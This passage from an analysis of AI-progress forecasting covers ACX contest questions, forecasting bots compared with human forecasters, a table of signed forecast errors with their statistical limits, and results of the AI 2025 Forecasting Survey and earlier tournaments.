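Readers were also unsure what "AI-created" meant. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten asked whether it covered a song that a person composed and an AI sang, or one whose lyrics began as an AI draft. The commenter's probability ranged from 5% to 80% depending on the answer. Another reader replied that the full criteria were on the question's page. Entrants who forecast from the title alone could easily have interpreted the question in different ways.

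The question about ARC-AGI-2 is the closest of the four to a direct measure of capability. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Entrants forecast the highest score that any system would achieve before 2027. In May 2026 Manifold's traders expected 93.9%, according to the list of related markets beside Manifold's *[ACX 2026] What percent of the top 5 human average score*. Traders in a separate market on the same list put the chance of a score above 95% at 72%. The two figures are compatible if traders thought a very high score likely but allowed for a much lower one.

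By May, traders had seen four months of new models, so the 93.9% cannot show whether entrants in January expected such rapid progress. A benchmark this close to its maximum can also measure little further progress. Manifold's traders were already betting on its successor, ARC-AGI-3, and gave a 64% chance that some AI would reach just 25% on it by the end of the year.

The policy question resolves Yes only if the United States enacts a federal law or executive order during 2026 that imposes at least one new AI safety requirement on a company or other private body that develops or deploys AI models. The examples in Manifold's *[ACX 2026] Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute* include compulsory risk assessments, incident reports and limits on access. State laws do not count.

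Manifold's price was 37% in early January, but only three people had traded, so it is weak evidence of what a crowd believed. The condition is harder to meet than the one in the 2024 question about LLM legislation, which a single member of Congress could meet by introducing a bill. It is still fairly easy to meet, because a president can issue an executive order without a vote and one new requirement would be enough.

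### Bots against human forecasters

The fourth question of 2026 is how the best bot's score in the contest will compare with the average score of the top five humans. A forecasting bot is a program that passes a question to a language model, usually with a search tool and a series of prompts, and submits the probability the model returns. When bots first joined in 2025, Alexander told Astral Codex Ten readers that the bots were the part of the contest he was most excited about.

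Metaculus had already been testing bots against professional forecasters in separate contests. In late 2024 a team of bots scored −8.9 against the professionals, up from −11.3 earlier. A score of zero would mean equal performance. A participant in the discussion of *Metaculus Q4 AI Benchmarking Bots Are Closing the Gap* called the result impressive but not statistically significant, and said several bots were certainly better than the median Metaculus forecaster.

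Bots had stronger results in the 2025 ACX contest. According to Astral Codex Ten, a bot called GreeneiBot2 finished 9th out of 2,975 and another, metac-o1+asknews, finished 11th. One high placing could have been luck, which matters a great deal over about 32 questions. Two in the top eleven are harder to attribute to luck, since bots were presumably a small minority of the entrants. The winner was a human, Peter Wildeford, who regularly finishes in the top 20 or so.

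By mid-2026 the gap between bots and professional forecasters was small. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a Metaculus comparison in which ordinary models such as Google's Gemini 3.1, without special forecasting software, were approaching the crowd's accuracy in May. Metaculus had estimated that good forecasting software improves a model's accuracy about as much as nine months of model progress. Alexander added that gain to the trend and estimated that the best bots were at about 31 points in July, against 36 for the top professionals. Bots were gaining 0.9 points a month, so they would catch up around the end of the year. This projection assumes that bots keep improving at the same rate, and it uses a Metaculus software estimate that was about nine months old. Several people in the field told Alexander that it understated the bots' performance.

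Results were similar when humans and bots competed directly. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a tournament of about fifty questions, humans took the first two places and a bot from the startup Preseen came third. Partway through the summer edition, two people and two bots from the spring top ten were in the top ten again, but Preseen's bot had fallen to 40th. Rankings changed too much between seasons for a single cup to show which side is better. Preseen's bot had also recently beaten every human in a finance-only tournament. Alexander judged the best humans and bots too close to tell apart, with bots perhaps slightly ahead in finance and humans slightly ahead elsewhere.

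The researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, because chance limits how accurate forecasts can be and good forecasters have nearly reached that limit. The results so far do not test this prediction, since bots have only just caught up. Alexander expects Astral Codex Ten readers to have a good idea within a year of whether bots will level off near the best humans or keep improving.

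In May, fifteen traders on Manifold thought the best bot in the 2026 contest would most likely earn 90% to 100% of the top five humans' average peer score. Their prices implied a 28% chance that it would beat that average.

The comparison puts bots at a disadvantage. Organisers identify the top five people after the results are in, from a field that probably runs to thousands, so those five will be lucky as well as skilled. The best bot is also selected this way, but presumably from a much smaller group, so it could be a better forecaster than the five people and still finish below 100%. The contest also scores only forecasts standing on 17 January, so the result will reflect bots built on the models of early 2026, however much better later models are.

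## Whether entrants under- or over-predicted AI progress

Seven contest questions about the pace of AI have resolved and have a forecast from near the start of the year. The signed error in the table is the outcome (1 for Yes, 0 for No) minus the forecast probability. A positive error means forecasters under-predicted AI progress, and a negative error means they over-predicted it.

| Progress question | Forecast | Date of forecast | Outcome | Signed error |
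|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI releases GPT-4 | 91% | Mid-February 2023* | Yes | +0.09 |
| A product like DALL-E, but for videos | 85% | Mid-February 2023* | Yes | +0.15 |
| An image model wins Alexander's bet | 71% | Mid-February 2023* | No | −0.71 |
| AI wins a programming competition | 42% | Mid-February 2023* | No | −0.42 |
| A damaging deepfake makes the front page | 39% | Mid-February 2023* | Yes | +0.61 |
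| Self-driving cars in rush-hour traffic | 21% | Mid-February 2023* | No | −0.21 |
| AI wins a coding contest on Codeforces | 16% | Early January 2024 | No | −0.16 |
| **Mean** | 52% | | 3 of 7 Yes (43%) | −0.09 |

\* Forecast made after the contest deadline.

All seven forecasts are the Manifold probabilities that Zvi Mowshowitz recorded. Manifold's traders were not quite the same people as the contest's entrants, so the table only approximates what entrants believed. On RyanBeck's Codeforces question, the Metaculus crowd received a baseline score of 89.8, about what a constant forecast of 7% would have received over the year. Using 7% instead of Manifold's 16% would change the mean by 0.01.

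The table omits company and policy events because they don't measure capability. AI would have been no more capable if Ilya Sutskever had stayed at OpenAI, and the Q* question was mostly about the company's secrecy. Similarly, the crowd forecast on Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* was 21% in mid-2026, and users cited a watered-down executive order as one reason for a low number. The table also omits the 2022 drug-discovery question because some of its answers were only Alexander's default. No progress question from 2025 is known to have resolved.

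### How much seven questions can show

A mean of −0.09 suggests slight over-prediction, but chance alone could easily produce it. If a forecast of p is right, the outcome has a variance of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50%. For ten independent questions forecast at 50%, the standard error of the mean signed error is √(0.25/10), or about 0.16. A bias has to be about twice the standard error to be distinguishable from chance, so ten such questions could not reveal a bias smaller than about 0.3.

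The seven actual questions give about the same precision as those ten, because confident forecasts leave less room for chance. Their variances add up to 1.20, so the standard error is √1.20/7, again about 0.16. The 95% range for the true bias therefore runs from about −0.40 (severe over-prediction) to +0.21 (substantial under-prediction). If Edwin Chen had accepted DALL-E 3's images for one more prompt in the image bet, the mean would have been +0.05.

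Even this calculation understates the uncertainty, because it treats the questions as independent. Six of them cover the same year, and a general speed-up or slowdown in AI would have affected several at once. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.2, the standard error rises to 0.23. Detecting a bias of 0.1 would take about 66 independent questions like these, and reaching that number would take decades at the rate of the past few years.

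### Problems with the choice of questions

Adding more questions would not help if the contests select them in a biased way. They may delete cases of fast progress by removing early events and annulling questions like the Starbucks one. But the crowd had put Starbucks at 75%, so a Yes would have added an error of only +0.25 and moved the mean to −0.05. If the deleted questions were forecast at 50% and would have resolved Yes, it would take two of them to make the mean positive and nine to show clear under-prediction. Organisers also annul questions for many ordinary reasons. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes a tournament in which 30 of 327 questions were annulled.

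Several questions also required more than a capable AI, such as a judge's approval or first place in a contest. Each extra condition makes No more likely, so an entrant who was right about the technology can look too optimistic about it. The errors are therefore a poor measure of what entrants thought AI could do, though still a fair measure of their forecasting, because entrants knew about the conditions and should have allowed for them. The mean error is +0.01 on the three questions that depended least on a judge or a contest (GPT-4, video and self-driving cars).

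Question writers also look for events that could go either way. The call for 2026 questions on Astral Codex Ten asked for any objective outcome that "might or might not happen". A writer who expects rapid progress will therefore set a harder test, so the share of questions that resolve Yes is useless as a measure of progress. The signed error mostly avoids this problem because it compares the outcome with the forecast. If forecasters are calibrated, their errors average zero whether the tests are hard or easy.

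However, a Yes or No doesn't show how large a surprise was. AI's enormous improvement at programming in 2024 appears in the table only as a question that resolved No, on which forecasters slightly over-predicted progress. The contests also miss developments that nobody thought to ask about. Numerical forecasts solve the first problem.

### The AI 2025 Forecasting Survey

The largest recent set of such forecasts is the AI 2025 Forecasting Survey, which the newsletter AI Digest opened in late 2024. Participants predicted AI's best scores on five benchmarks by the end of 2025, the revenue of three AI companies, public concern about AI, and whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. The research group Epoch AI analysed the results and counted 421 forecasters, most of them recruited through X and the newsletter. Nearly three-quarters had professional or academic experience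 in AI, though usually five years or less.

These people expected a great deal from AI. Half thought machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that this would turn out extremely badly.

| Survey question | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is an expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
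| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |
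| OpenAI raises its cybersecurity rating to medium | Low | 60% | Yes |
| OpenAI raises its model autonomy rating to medium | Low | 65% | Yes |
| OpenAI raises its chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear rating to high | Medium | 30% | Yes |
| OpenAI raises its persuasion rating to high | Medium | 40% | Unresolved |

The starting scores soon went out of date. In December 2024, OpenAI announced o3, which scored about 72% on SWE-bench Verified and 24% on FrontierMath. About two-thirds of respondents made their forecasts after that announcement.

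Epoch AI concluded that the benchmark forecasts were mostly accurate. That is clearly true of RE-Bench and FrontierMath. Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast "fairly close" when the best known score was 66.3%, but later corrected that score to 72.6%, nearly 13 points above the forecast. On Cybench, the median respondent expected AI to gain 27 points, and it gained 47. Progress fell short of the forecast only on SWE-bench Verified, where the gain over o3 was about 9 points instead of the predicted 16. The benchmark forecasts were good overall, and the larger misses were under-predictions.

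Many of the respondents who explained their Cybench forecasts thought that AI companies would avoid publishing high scores, since a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. Others called the test hard without working out what the recent trend implied. On SWE-bench Verified, respondents expected companies to train specifically for the benchmark because they liked to advertise their scores on it. Epoch AI found this reasonable and was puzzled that scores had not come closer to 90%, since 87% of the problems had each been solved by at least one model.

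The biggest surprise was revenue, which reached almost twice the median forecast. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was OpenAI's revenue from August 2024 rather than the year-end figure of about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, which would give at most $19.2 billion even from the corrected figure, while actual growth was about 4.8-fold.

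Respondents underestimated all three of the OpenAI ratings that resolved, with a mean signed error of +0.48. If their probabilities had been right and the ratings independent, all three ratings would have gone up about 12% of the time. Their worst error was on chemical and biological weapons, where many doubted that a model could give meaningful help to people without expertise. OpenAI decides the ratings itself, so they have the same weakness as the contests' judged questions. It dropped the persuasion category in April 2025, so that question has no answer.

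Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted faster progress on benchmarks than those who expected it later, but the two groups scored about the same overall. In *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Eli Lifland suggested that if the benchmark forecasts proved accurate, the world would "naively" be on track for human-level AI in 2030, the median respondent's date. The groups' similar scores are a good reason to resist that inference, because people can agree about next year's benchmarks and still disagree about how much benchmarks have to do with replacing human workers.

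High-ranking forecasters also made errors in both directions. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third, wrote on Planned Obsolescence in January 2026 that she had expected too much progress on almost every benchmark. Her revenue forecast, about $17 billion, was too low. Three staff members of the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, placed 10th, 16th and 41st. Relative to other respondents, each did worst on a coding or research benchmark where they had expected faster progress.

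### Benchmarks and wider effects in earlier tournaments

The contests had too few AI questions to show whether forecasters under- or over-predict progress, but an older tournament had enough. In 2019 the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions on AI progress from Metaculus. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed the 69 that had clearly resolved and found no overall bias. Forecasters under-predicted benchmark scores but over-predicted computing power and the number of research papers. They also slightly over-predicted economic measures such as technology companies' share prices, but that could be due to chance.

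Opposite errors in different categories had cancelled out, and the same may have happened with the seven contest questions. Prieto used the forecasts as they stood when each question closed, so people forecasting at the start could have been further off. He also doubted that some of the measures had much to do with AI. For instance, the computing questions included some about the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations.

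In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts for MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams. The first results were more one-sided. Forecasters expected a best MATH score of about 13% by mid-2022, and the actual score was about 50%. A year later both Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd forecast well, but forecasts on the site Hypermind were still much too low for MMLU, and superforecasters in a separate tournament appeared too cautious on both tests.

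These results fit the contests in one respect. In 2023 and 2024, contest forecasters expected too much when AI had to win a competition or drive in rush-hour traffic, and forecasters in the Open Philanthropy tournament also expected too much outside benchmarks. The public concern question in the 2025 survey fits this pattern too. Revenue is an exception, because it is clearly a real-world measure and grew far faster than an unusually optimistic group expected. The deepfake question is another exception, but it is weaker evidence because its outcome depended so much on interpretation.

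### Reviews of forecasts for 2026

Forecasters who have reviewed their predictions for 2026 mostly say they expected too little progress. On 14 January, three days before the ACX snapshot, Cotra forecast the length of the longest task that AI would be able to complete about half the time by the end of the year. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by the time a human expert would need. The record was then just under five hours. Cotra explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December, which Cotra raised to 24 in case progress had sped up. By early March the forecast already seemed "much too conservative".

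Manifold's traders had similar expectations. In early February, on *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026*, they put the chance of more than 20 hours at 53% and of more than 45 hours at 9%. According to *METR Time Horizons*, time horizons were by then growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. Tenfold growth from the January record would give about 48 hours. Anyone who relied on the older trend was therefore likely to forecast too low, although *METR Time Horizons* also predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027.

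Cotra also made ten predictions about specific tasks, giving five of them about an 80% chance and five harder ones about 20%, so about five should come true by the end of the year. In a review on Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra judged that AI had clearly achieved two by 13 August, playing Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old and solving the hardest problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI had probably also made a simple visual novel, and Cotra counted research good enough for a top mathematics journal as achieved "in spirit". No AI was known to have planned a wedding. Cotra estimated that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than predicted, with mathematics furthest ahead and logistics and video roughly on schedule. Even if seven of the ten predictions come true, that will be only about 1.6 standard errors above the expected five.

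Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes a similar change of mind. The researcher's estimate of the chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 rose from around 15% to just under 30%. The increase is evidence that AI progress surprised the researcher, but the forecast can't be scored yet.

Reviews written partway through a year tend to exaggerate under-prediction, because a forecast that AI passes in March is already known to be too low, while one that was too high can't be proved wrong until December. People may also be more likely to write about a surprise than about a forecast that is on track. Cotra's August review is less vulnerable to this than the March one because it covers all ten predictions, including those that AI was far from achieving.

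Two questions in the 2026 ACX contest can test these impressions using forecasts made before the surprises. One is whether METR will estimate that an AI can complete tasks of at least three hours with 80% reliability. A comment on Manifold's *[ACX 2026] Will an AI model reach a 3 hour time horizon* cites a price of 59%, which had risen to 79% by 25 March and 86% by 19 April. The other is what the year's best score on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles will be. In February, weeks after the snapshot, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think raised the record from 54% to 84.6%, according to Manifold's *Will any AI model score above 90% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. The Metaculus crowd expected 96.5% by July, but only the January forecasts can show whether entrants anticipated the jump.
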